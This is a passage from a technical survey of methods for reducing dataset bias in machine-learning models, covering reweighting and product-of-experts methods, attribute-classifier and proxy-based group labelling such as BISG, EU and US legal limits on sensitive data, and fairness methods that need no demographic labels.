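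| $\rho$ in training | Standard, original | ReBias, original | Standard, rerun | ReBias, rerun | Standard, FLAC paper | ReBias, FLAC paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 21.1 | 11.8 | 26.5 |
| 0.997 | 33.4 | 64.2 | 48.6 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| 0.995 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| 0.990 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 90.8 | 88.4 |

Chakraborty and Das describe their results as within 1% of the original, but at $\rho = 0.997$ their standard model scored 15 points higher than the published one. The ReBias scores agree fairly well across the three sources, but the standard scores at that setting range from 33.4% to 62.5%. Most of the 31-point gain in the original paper therefore seems to come from a weak baseline. The gain at 0.999 appears in all three sources, and there is none at 0.990. Chakraborty and Das also tested correlations from 0.98 down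 to 0.85, where standard training scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than ReBias.

They could not reproduce the ImageNet result. Their graphics card limited them to batches of 16 images instead of 128, and training broke down after the first pass through the data. Adding up gradients over eight batches did not help, since HSIC compares images within a batch. Bahng and colleagues confirmed that HSIC needs large batches, so the failure is more likely due to the small batches than to an error in the original result.

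### RUBi: a model that receives only the question

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, the model can answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the photograph. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) report in *RUBi* that a question-only model answers about 44% of the questions correctly on VQA v2, a standard dataset. The developer can isolate this source of bias exactly by withholding the photograph.

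RUBi adds a question-only branch to the main model during training. The branch turns the question $q$ into a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and the mask multiplies the scores that the main model $f$ computes from the image $v$ and the question:

$$f_{\text{masked}}(v,q) = f(v,q) \odot \sigma\big(n(q)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the branch's network, $\sigma$ the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplication answer by answer. In Cadene and colleagues' worked example, the mask favours "yellow". For a yellow banana, it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94 and cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from the example. For a green banana, it raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. A second loss trains the branch to predict answers from the question, but does not update the question encoder shared with the main model. The developer removes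 the branch after training.

RUBi raised accuracy from 38.5% to 47.1% on VQA-CP v2, a version of the data in which the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and test. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on all other questions. The overall gain is therefore weak evidence that the model became better at open-ended questions about what a photograph shows.

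The question alone can also help a model answer correctly. If a photograph is blurred, "yellow" is the best guess for the colour of a banana. RUBi discourages such guesses, and it lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.2% on VQA v2, where training and test answers have the same distribution. Cadene and colleagues respond that models can score better on such a test by using the shortcuts that RUBi is meant to remove, and that rival methods lose up to 3.8 points.

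### Product of experts

The product of experts applies the same idea to any bias that a simple model can capture. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model on the biasing features, such as the number of words that two sentences share. They then freeze it and train the main model as part of a pair. If $p_c$ is the main model's probability for class $c$ and $b_c$ the bias-only model's, the pair predicts

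$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{p_c\, b_c}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}$$

The loss is computed on $\hat{p}$, but it updates only the main model, which is used alone after training. The formula is equivalent to adding $\log b_c$ to the main model's score for each class. Bias-balanced logits make the same adjustment using frequencies counted from attribute labels. Without those labels, the bias-only model's output replaces the frequencies.

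The effect on training follows from the gradient. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the main model's score for the correct class $y$ has size $1 - \hat{p}_y$. Suppose there are two classes and the main model is undecided, with $p = (0.5, 0.5)$. The pair's prediction then equals $b$:

- On a bias-aligned example, the bias-only model gives the correct class 0.95, and the gradient is 0.05.
- On a bias-conflicting example, it gives the correct class 0.05, and the gradient is 0.95.

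The conflicting example's gradient is 19 times as large as the other example's, whereas standard training would give both a gradient of 0.5. The difference persists as the main model improves. When the main model gives the conflicting example's correct class a probability of 0.9, the two models combined still give it only 0.32, so the gradient is 0.68.

Clark and colleagues justify the product by assuming that the biasing features $x^b$ and everything else in the example, $x^{-b}$, are independent once the class is known. Bayes' rule then gives

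$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

If the bias-only model supplies the second factor, the main model has to learn the first, which is the unbiased predictor. (They drop $p(c)$, partly because the classes are balanced in some of their datasets.)

They tested the assumption on pairs of sentences with an added token that usually gave away the class. A second token, hidden from the bias-only model, showed whether the first was reliable or random. When it was random, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model's prediction and gave the indicated class an average probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%. Their remedy, learned-mixin, multiplies $\log b$ by a factor $g(x)$ that the main model learns, so that it can switch the bias-only model off. This raised accuracy on test data with a random first token from 71.9% to 75.8%. A further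 version adds a penalty to keep the factor from dropping to zero where the bias matters.

On VQA-CP v2, the plain product reached 39.9%, barely above the 39.2% of standard training. Learned-mixin reached 48.7%, and 52.1% with the penalty. But Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test set, because they had no other data with a changed bias. A developer in the same position would have no such test set, so the 52.1% figure is probably too optimistic. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that models relying on shared words fail, the product raised accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%. Weighting each example by $1 - b_y$ raised it to 69.2%.

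If the bias-only model captures useful features, the main model gets little training on the examples where those features matter. *Guide the Learner* (2023) objects that an example the bias-only model classifies correctly is not necessarily biased. Its remedy also compares which words the two models rely on. Clark and colleagues concede that their method reduces the effective amount of training data, and they suspect that a full solution would have to control how the model solves each example.

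Overconfidence causes a related problem. If a bias-only model is right 95% of the time but reports 99%, the 19-fold difference becomes 99-fold. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021) shows that correcting this overconfidence can improve accuracy on both ordinary and changed data. The two models can also be trained together, as in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), where the bias-only loss does not update the parameters they share. The method is still used for language tasks, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) notes that a second model adds training time.

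Results on images are less clear. Bahng and colleagues report that learned-mixin's average accuracy on Biased MNIST fell to 15.2% when the test data had the same bias as the training data. But Chakraborty and Das found that the code released with ReBias did not implement learned-mixin as an ensemble, so this result provides little evidence about the original method.

### Randomising the attribute

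In augmentation, the developer changes the biasing attribute at random and keeps the target label, so that the attribute no longer predicts the target. This needs no auxiliary model of the bias. In Waterbirds, for example, pasting each bird onto a randomly chosen background would lower the share of images whose background matches the bird type from 95% to 50%. If the developer also kept the original images, the share would be 72.5%, so some of the correlation would remain.

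Stylized ImageNet targets texture bias by repainting each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Chun and Park (2021) point out in *StyleAugment* that the repainting also damages the objects. Training only on repainted images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Each photograph also gets only one painting, which limits the variety.

StyleAugment takes the new texture from another photograph in the same batch. An encoder turns the two images into features, and the method gives the features of the first image, $f_c$, the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of the second:

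$$f_{\text{new}} = \sigma_s\, \frac{f_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \mu_s$$

A decoder turns the result back into an image, and the model trains on both the new image and the original. On the nine-class ImageNet subset, accuracy averaged over textures was 92.6%, compared with 90.5% for ReBias and 86.6% for Stylized ImageNet.

This approach assumes that the transformation changes the biasing attribute and nothing that defines the class. Chun and Park concede that their images still lose some of the original content. They tried a method that preserves edges and transfers only colour, but it did better on ordinary images and worse on changed ones, so they accept the loss of content in exchange for robustness.

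Their comparison also raises doubts about how much it helps to identify texture as the bias. Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice pairs of training images and use no description of any bias, reached 91.4% and 91.8%, both above ReBias. The ReBias figures match those in the original paper, so differences in training between the two studies may explain part of the gap. Chun is also an author of ReBias, so the comparison is less likely to be slanted against it.

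### FLAC: borrowing an attribute classifier

Some attributes lack labels in the developer's data but have them elsewhere. FLAC trains its bias-capturing model on such a dataset. For the CelebA photographs, Sarridis and colleagues trained it to predict sex from FairFace, another collection of faces, and it was 95.79% accurate. FLAC does not turn the predictions into group labels. It uses the model's features to compare pairs of images:

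1. For images $i$ and $j$ with features $\mathbf{b}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$, compute the similarity $K = 1/(1 + \lVert \mathbf{b}_i - \mathbf{b}_j \rVert)$.
2. Assume that the two share the attribute value if $K$ is above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarities.
3. Keep only pairs with the same class and different attribute values, or with different classes and the same attribute value.
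4. Train the main model so that its similarities for these pairs match the bias-capturing model's dissimilarities, $1 - K$, after normalising both.

Two blond people of different sexes therefore move closer together in the main model's features, while a blond woman and a dark-haired woman move apart. Standard training gets these pairs wrong when it relies on sex.

On Biased MNIST with $\rho = 0.999$, FLAC reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for the best rival without attribute labels and 11.8% for standard training. FLAC's training images also had their colours randomly changed, which directly randomises the biasing attribute. Without this augmentation, FLAC reached 89.4%, so about five points of its 29-point lead come from the colour changes. On CelebA, Sarridis and colleagues report an 18.1-point gain over earlier methods without attribute labels.

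FLAC relies on the borrowed model working on the new data and separating the attribute values cleanly. If the model's features also reflect the target, it will tend to represent two images of the same class similarly. Step 3 then drops many of the same-class pairs that FLAC should bring together, and step 4 pulls the rest together less strongly. Sarridis and colleagues argue that wrong guesses about the attribute do no harm, because FLAC always aims to bring images of the same class together and move different classes apart. That argument covers a pair that FLAC wrongly includes, but not a rare pair that it wrongly leaves out. Their proof that FLAC removes information about the attribute also assumes a nearly perfect bias-capturing model.

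### Labels from a vision-language model

If no dataset records the attribute, a developer may be able to describe its values in words. Vision-language models such as CLIP, trained on images with captions, place images and text in a shared space. For Waterbirds, the developer could write "a bird on water" and "a bird on land" and label each photograph with the nearer description. This is called zero-shot labelling, because it needs no labelled examples of the attribute. The labels can serve as pseudo-labels for Group DRO or any other method that needs group labels.

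Zero-shot labelling assumes that the vision-language model matches each sentence to the background and not to the bird. But the model may itself have learned to associate gulls with water. If so, it will tend to label a gull on a beach as "on water", and its mistakes will fall on the bias-conflicting images that the developer most needs to find.

Recent methods can use these models without assigning each image to a group. One example is MAVias, which Sarridis and colleagues include in their 2025 VB-Mitigator framework. It generates descriptive tags for each image, assesses which are relevant to the class, and encodes the others with a vision-language model. Training then penalises the main model for relying on the features those other tags describe. Because a model generates the tags, MAVias can also flag possible biases that nobody has named.

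### Why 95% accuracy may not be enough

Even an accurate attribute classifier can produce poor group labels, because bias-conflicting examples are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 examples are bias-conflicting and the classifier is 95% accurate on both kinds. It correctly marks 4.75 of the 5 as conflicting. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other 95, which is another 4.75. Half of the examples it marks as conflicting are therefore bias-aligned. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the examples is bias-conflicting and the classifier has accuracy $r$, the proportion of marked examples that really are conflicting is

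$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

| Share of bias-conflicting examples | 90% accurate | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 32% | 50% | 84% |
| 1% | 8% | 16% | 50% |

If the sex classifier that FLAC borrowed for CelebA is 95.79% accurate for both sexes, it correctly labels 1,329 of the 1,387 blond men in the training set but also labels 963 of the 22,880 blond women as men. Women then make up 42% of the people it labels as blond men. Surnames and other proxies often used for people's unrecorded characteristics have the same problem.

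Errors in the estimated background labels weaken mitigation methods but do not make them useless. With a 95% accurate background classifier, the estimated group "waterbird on land" in Waterbirds would contain about 53 images with land backgrounds and 53 with water. A model that used only the background would misclassify half of this group instead of all of it. Group DRO would still give the group extra weight, but half of that weight would go to images that such a model already classifies correctly. A person could remove these errors by checking only the images marked as having mismatched birds and backgrounds, about 456 out of 4,795.

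Checking the marked images does not recover the conflicting ones that the classifier missed, and overall accuracy does not show how many it missed. A classifier that labelled every waterbird "water" and every landbird "land" would be 95% accurate on the Waterbirds backgrounds but miss every bias-conflicting image. The developer needs to measure accuracy on the bias-conflicting examples, which requires at least a few recorded values.

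## What if the attribute is a protected characteristic that was never recorded?

A lender can suspect racial bias in its credit model without having recorded any applicant's race. Race is then a known but unlabelled attribute, like an unlabelled background in a bird photograph, but the methods that work for backgrounds seldom transfer. The lender cannot swap an applicant's race at random and leave the rest of the file unchanged, because address, income and work history are all correlated with race.

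Labels may be missing because the law forbids asking for them in some settings, or because an organisation can ask only some people. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of US health plans, which can request race and ethnicity from new members but cannot obtain it for existing ones. Some people also refuse to answer, and a person may tell a doctor about their sexual orientation but not a bank. If people who fear discrimination refuse more often, the recorded answers will not represent the people whose answers are missing. The categories are also contested, and a form with a single box for race has no good option for someone whose parents belong to different groups.

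### What the law allows

In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by default prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so developers have more freedom to record them. Because the ban covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, it may also apply to an ethnicity estimated from a surname.

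The exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in EU or national law. The EU AI Act provides a legal basis of the second kind. Its original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted that paragraph and inserted a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary. The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

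- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
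- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. For them, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension does not require them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so, but only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The conditions also limit audits, because deleting the data makes it hard to test next year's model on the same people, and the ban on access by other parties seems to rule out giving the data to an outside auditor.

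A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. EU governments agreed their position in October 2026, but negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has one too, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission's proposed exception for AI would apply only where a developer does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the dataset anyway. It would therefore not help a developer who wants to record ethnicity for an audit.

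Under Regulation B, a US creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies (FDIC, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). The Federal Reserve Board's 2003 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, kept the ban for non-mortgage credit but added an exception for self-tests, in which a lender collects the data to check its own compliance. Mortgage lenders do report applicants' race to the government, so researchers test proxy methods on mortgage data.

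US lenders now have less reason to run such tests. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, which concern neutral-looking rules that disadvantage one group (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Other federal agencies had already done so. In October, two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in Regulation B, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

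### Estimating race from surname and address

When the characteristic is missing, auditors often estimate it from a proxy. The best-known method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname $s$ and place of residence $g$ with census data. BISG assumes that surname and residence are independent among people of the same race $r$. Bayes' rule then gives

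$$P(r \mid s, g) \;\propto\; P(r \mid s)\, P(g \mid r) \;\propto\; \frac{P(r \mid s)\, P(r \mid g)}{P(r)}$$

In one census tract in Autauga County, Alabama, 86% of adults are white and 10% are Black, according to Chen and colleagues. Suppose an applicant from that tract has a surname that is somewhat more common among Black people. The surname and national shares below are invented for illustration.

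| Group | Share of people with the surname | Share of the tract | Share of all adults | Surname × tract ÷ all adults | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 86% | 65% | 0.529 | 55% |
| Black | 50% | 10% | 12% | 0.417 | 43% |
| Other | 10% | 4% | 23% | 0.017 | 2% |

Based on the surname alone, the applicant is most likely Black, but adding the address makes white the most likely group. An auditor who assigns the most likely group would record the applicant as white, with a 45% chance of being wrong. If the auditor assigned a group only when its probability was at least 80%, this applicant would be left out.

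US regulators used BISG estimates in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, according to Chen and colleagues. Critics attacked the method, partly because studies had found that it exaggerated disparities.

### How a threshold distorts the measured gap

Chen and colleagues try to explain that exaggeration. They measure demographic disparity, the gap $\delta$ in approval rates between an advantaged group $a$ and a disadvantaged group $b$. This is the signed version of Li and colleagues' measure of dependence.

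The thresholded method assigns each person to a group if the estimated probability is above a cutoff $q$, and then compares the groups' approval rates. Chen and colleagues propose a weighted alternative, which counts each person partly in both groups:

$$\hat\mu_W(u) = \frac{\sum_i P(A_i = u \mid Z_i)\, Y_i}{\sum_i P(A_i = u \mid Z_i)}, \qquad \hat\delta_W = \hat\mu_W(a) - \hat\mu_W(b)$$

$Z_i$ stands for the proxy, such as an address, and $Y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ gets the loan.

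Two of the paper's examples show how the methods go wrong. A town has a high-income neighbourhood with 70 people from group $a$ and 30 from $b$, and a low-income one with 30 from $a$ and 70 from $b$. With a cutoff of 0.5, everyone in the first neighbourhood counts as $a$ and everyone in the second as $b$. In the first example, the lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. In the second, it approves 70% of $a$ and 80% of $b$ in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% of $a$ and 30% of $b$ in the low-income one. The weighted figures follow from the paper's formula.

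| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve by income only | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Favour $b$ within each neighbourhood | 10% | 46% | 18% |

In the first example, the method mislabels the 30 members of $b$ who live in the richer neighbourhood. They all got loans, so moving them into $a$ removes every loan recipient from the estimated group $b$. The mistakes depend on the outcome because address is related to both race and income.

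The weighted method has only one source of error. In a large sample, its estimate for group $u$ is off by

$$\hat\mu_W(u) - \mu(u) \;\to\; -\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{1}[A=u],\, Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A=u)}$$

The covariance is zero if people with the same proxy value have the same chance of approval regardless of group. This holds when $Z$ contains every input to a deterministic credit model, because those inputs determine the decision. A developer could build such a proxy for its own model, but would need a dataset with both race and all those inputs, and the census does not record credit histories.

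Chen and colleagues tested the methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded race. With location as the only proxy, thresholding underestimated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants but was about right for white applicants, so it exaggerated the gaps. The error grew with the cutoff, and the share of applicants left unclassified rose from 6.5% at a cutoff of 0.5 to 63% at 0.9. Weighting underestimated the gaps, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

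In the second example, both estimates are above the true gap, so the two cannot be treated as upper and lower limits. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated the gap. The error was smaller at a low cutoff because two opposing errors happened to offset each other in these data. An auditor without recorded race cannot check whether they do so elsewhere, so the smaller error does not make that cutoff a safe choice.

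### When the data identify only a range

A better formula cannot remove all of this uncertainty. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) studies auditors who have one dataset with decisions and proxies and another with proxies and the protected characteristic, but no data linking a person's decision to their protected characteristic. The paper shows that such data are usually consistent with many values of the disparity, and it derives the tightest range that contains them all.

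For each proxy value $z$, the share of people who are both in group $a$ and approved has these limits:

$$\max\{0,\; P(a \mid z) + P(Y{=}1 \mid z) - 1\} \;\le\; P(a, Y{=}1 \mid z) \;\le\; \min\{P(a \mid z),\; P(Y{=}1 \mid z)\}$$

In the second lending example, the auditor knows that the high-income neighbourhood has 70 members of $a$ and 73 approvals, so between 43 and 70 of those approvals went to $a$. In the other neighbourhood, with 30 members of $a$ and 27 approvals, the number is between 0 and 27. Group $a$ therefore received between 43 and 97 of the 100 loans. The gap could be anywhere from −14 to +94 percentage points, so the auditor cannot tell which group has the higher approval rate.

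Assumptions and better proxies both narrow the range. If the auditor can justify assuming that approval rates for neighbours from different groups differ by at most 10 points, the range shrinks to 10–27 points. In the first lending example, where everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision, the lower and upper limits are both 40 points.

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that errors in BISG's probabilities often correlate with the outcome, which generally makes disparities look too small, as with Chen and colleagues' weighted method. Their method, BIRDiE, doesn't require these errors to be unrelated to the outcome. It assumes instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. On North Carolina voter records, which include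 race, BIRDiE reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84% compared with existing methods. Its assumption would fail for a lender whose staff treat applicants differently because of their names.

### Measuring groups without classifying people

An auditor needs group totals and can estimate them without assigning a race to any individual. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, a set of methods for estimating how common a class is in a sample. The auditor estimates the protected group's share of approved applicants and its share of rejected ones, then combines these shares with the total numbers approved and rejected to calculate each group's approval rate.

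One standard method corrects for known error rates. If a classifier marks a share $m$ of a sample as belonging to the group, detects a share $t$ of real members and wrongly marks a share $f$ of everyone else, the group's true share is

$$p = \frac{m - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose $t$ is 80% and $f$ is 10%, and a lender approves 500 people and rejects 500. The classifier marks 24% of the approved and 38% of the rejected, so the corrected shares are 20% and 40%, or 100 and 200 people. The group's approval rate is then 100 out of 300, or 33%, compared with 57% for everyone else. Without the correction, the gap would appear to be 16 points instead of 24.

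Random errors shrink a measured gap, while the neighbourhood errors in Chen and colleagues' examples inflate it. The correction works only if the classifier has the same error rates among approved and rejected applicants. An address-based classifier is unlikely to meet that condition, because richer areas have more approvals and a different racial makeup.

### Training on estimated groups

Developers can also use proxy labels to change the model, for instance as the groups in Group DRO. When the protected group is small, many of the people a proxy assigns to it will belong to other groups because, as with rare backgrounds, even a low error rate among the many people outside the group produces many wrong assignments. A model can also look fair on the estimated groups but be unfair on the real ones.

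Serena Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, put a limit on this hidden unfairness. The limit depends on how far the distribution of each estimated group is from that of the real group. In the two-neighbourhood town, 30% of each estimated group is the wrong people. A lender that approved half of each neighbourhood would have a measured gap of zero. But those approved could include 50 members of $a$ in the first neighbourhood and 30 in the second, which makes the real approval rates 80% for $a$ and 20% for $b$.

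Their remedy is to enforce the fairness criterion for every grouping consistent with the proxy's known error rates. In two case studies, this gave better results for the true groups than training directly on the proxy labels. The developer still needs a trustworthy estimate of the proxy's errors, and the model loses some accuracy because it must also meet the criterion for groupings that do not exist.

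US lenders also face a legal obstacle. Chen and colleagues note that regulators may use estimated race to assess disparities, but that nobody may use it to make the lending decision. A developer would need legal advice on whether training with estimated race counts as using it to make the decision.

### Protecting any sufficiently large group

A developer can avoid estimating group membership altogether by protecting every subpopulation above a certain size. If the smallest group of concern makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population $P$, the worst case over all such subpopulations $Q$ is

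$$\max_{Q:\; P = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha) Q'} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. This is the average loss among the worst-off share $\alpha$ of people. Any group that makes up at least that share must have an average loss no higher than this, whether or not anyone can name the group.

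Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) use a related objective in *Fairness without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. It takes the worst case over all distributions within a chosen chi-squared distance of the training distribution, a set large enough to include every group of the required size:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta} \Big\{ C \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta) - \eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta \Big\}$$

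The developer sets a larger constant $C$ to protect smaller groups. In training, examples with a loss below $\eta$ have no effect, and the others count in proportion to how far their loss exceeds $\eta$.

Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned about services that retrain on data from their own users. People who get poor results leave, so the next training set contains fewer people like them, and standard training gives them even less weight. Suppose 20% of users belong to a minority, nobody new joins, and each round the service keeps 90% of the majority but 70% of the minority. After five rounds, the minority makes up less than 7% of users. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that their objective can keep this loss under control. They also tested it on text autocomplete, with tweets in African-American English as the minority's text, and found that it improved satisfaction among minority users.

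Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which Lahoti and colleagues introduced in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), looks for groups that the recorded data can describe. A second model, the adversary, gives each example a score $f_\phi(x_i, y_i)$ from its features and target label. The main model minimises the weighted loss while the adversary tries to raise it:

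$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i = 1 + n\, \frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j, y_j)}$$

If the adversary scores 100 people at 0.8 and 900 at 0.2, their weights are about 4.1 and 1.8. The 1 added to each weight keeps every example in training. To give the right people high weights, the adversary must learn a pattern associated with high loss, such as a combination of occupation and education.

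Lahoti and colleagues hid race and sex during training and used them only to evaluate the results. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC for the worst-off group improved on census-income and law-school data but not on COMPAS, a smaller dataset about reoffending.

### High loss and disadvantage

A person can have a high loss because the model serves their group badly or because their target label is wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 50 have wrong labels and another 50 belong to a poorly served group. The model gives the recorded class a probability of 0.05 for the mislabelled people, 0.4 for the poorly served group and 0.95 for everyone else, so their losses are 3.0, 0.92 and 0.05. A method that optimises for the 5% of people with the highest losses would put all its weight on the mislabelled people. With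 the chi-squared objective and $\eta = 0.5$, they would get about 86% of the weight. The model would learn to repeat the label errors, and its predictions for similar people with correct labels would get worse.

ARL is less vulnerable to this problem if the adversary is simple. Random errors follow no pattern in the features alone, and a linear adversary cannot pick out every case in which features and label disagree, as a more powerful one could. But even a simple adversary will find errors that cluster in one part of the population, such as patients at a hospital that records diagnoses carelessly, and training will then put more weight on those errors.

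A model can also have a low loss on disadvantaged people. If past loan officers unfairly rejected most applicants from a group and the model trains on those decisions, it may predict the rejections almost perfectly. Neither method would then give the group extra weight. Both address uneven performance, so they do not stop a model from accurately reproducing discrimination.

### Should organisations collect the data?

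The limits on proxies are a reason to collect the protected attribute itself. Without recorded values, an auditor may be unable to tell which group is worse off, and a developer who trains with ARL cannot check whether it helped the people it was meant to help. The European Parliament and Council accept this argument in the recital to Article 4a, which describes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest. Even when race is left out of the data, a model can still use it through addresses and surnames.

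Opponents of collection point out that a record made for an audit can later be used for other purposes. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jewish residents. Leaks can expose a person's health or sexual orientation, and a lender that has race on file could use it to discriminate. Inferring the attribute avoids having to ask for it, but the person has not agreed to the inference, may never learn of it and has no easy way to correct a mistake.

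Some of this conflict disappears if the auditor needs only totals, because quantification produces no list of people by race. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues for deliberately inaccurate proxies, which reveal less about each person. Its method combines three suitable proxies to correct the estimate, and it worked on COMPAS with proxies only about 69% accurate.

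Another option is to collect the attribute through a voluntary survey kept apart from the decision system. With 1,600 answers from each of two groups and approval rates near 50%, an auditor can measure the gap to within about 3.5 points. That margin accounts only for sampling error, so the estimate can still be biased if the people who answer differ from those who refuse.

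## How do methods infer hidden groups when the bias is unknown?

Methods for unknown biases estimate groups from a trained model, whose errors, confidence and internal features often differ on bias-conflicting examples. They rely on the model because, when nobody has identified the biasing attribute, a developer cannot describe it, use an existing classifier for it or look up a proxy. The methods then use the estimated groups to train a model with tools developed for labelled data, such as reweighting or Group DRO.

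Four families of methods for inferring hidden groups date from 2020 to 2022. Each relies on an assumption about the observable effects of the bias, and an impossibility theorem shows that some assumption is unavoidable.

| Signal of group membership | Assumption | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Errors or high loss | The model learns the bias before the target | Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice |
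| Clusters of features within a class | Hidden groups form separate clusters | GEORGE |
| The split for which the model's scores are least consistent | The model relies mainly on the bias | EIIL |
| The split with the widest gap in the model's confidence | A large gap within a class reflects a bias | DebiAN |

### Errors of a biased model

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, first examined when a bias does harm. They trained a classifier on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which 99% of the images had the colour associated with their digit. On test images whose colours were unrelated to their digits, it named the right digit 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When colour was the target and the digit was the biasing attribute, accuracy was 99.97%. The bias did harm only when it was easier to learn than the target. In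 the harmful case, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and fell later.

Learning from Failure (LfF) uses this difference by training two networks side by side. The first, $f_B$, is meant to become as biased as possible. It minimises the generalised cross-entropy, whose gradient is that of ordinary cross-entropy (CE) multiplied by a power of $p_y$, the probability that the network gives the correct class:

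$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla\, \mathrm{GCE} = p_y^{\,q}\; \nabla\, \mathrm{CE}$$

With $q = 0.7$, the factor is 0.93 for an example with $p_y = 0.9$ and 0.20 for one with $p_y = 0.1$. The network therefore learns relatively little from the examples it finds difficult, and a shortcut that it picks up early becomes stronger. The second network, $f_D$, is the one the developer keeps. Its loss on each example has the weight

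$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

Suppose $f_D$ gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5. If $f_B$ gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, as it might on a bias-aligned example, the example's weight is 0.014. If $f_B$ gives it 0.05, the weight is 0.81, which is 57 times as large. Clark and colleagues' product of experts has a similar effect, but the developer has to describe the bias to build its bias-only model.

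LfF works only if $f_B$ does not learn the target. On Colored MNIST, the method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%, but it reached only 49.9% when $f_B$ was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, because $f_B$ then also learned something about the digits.

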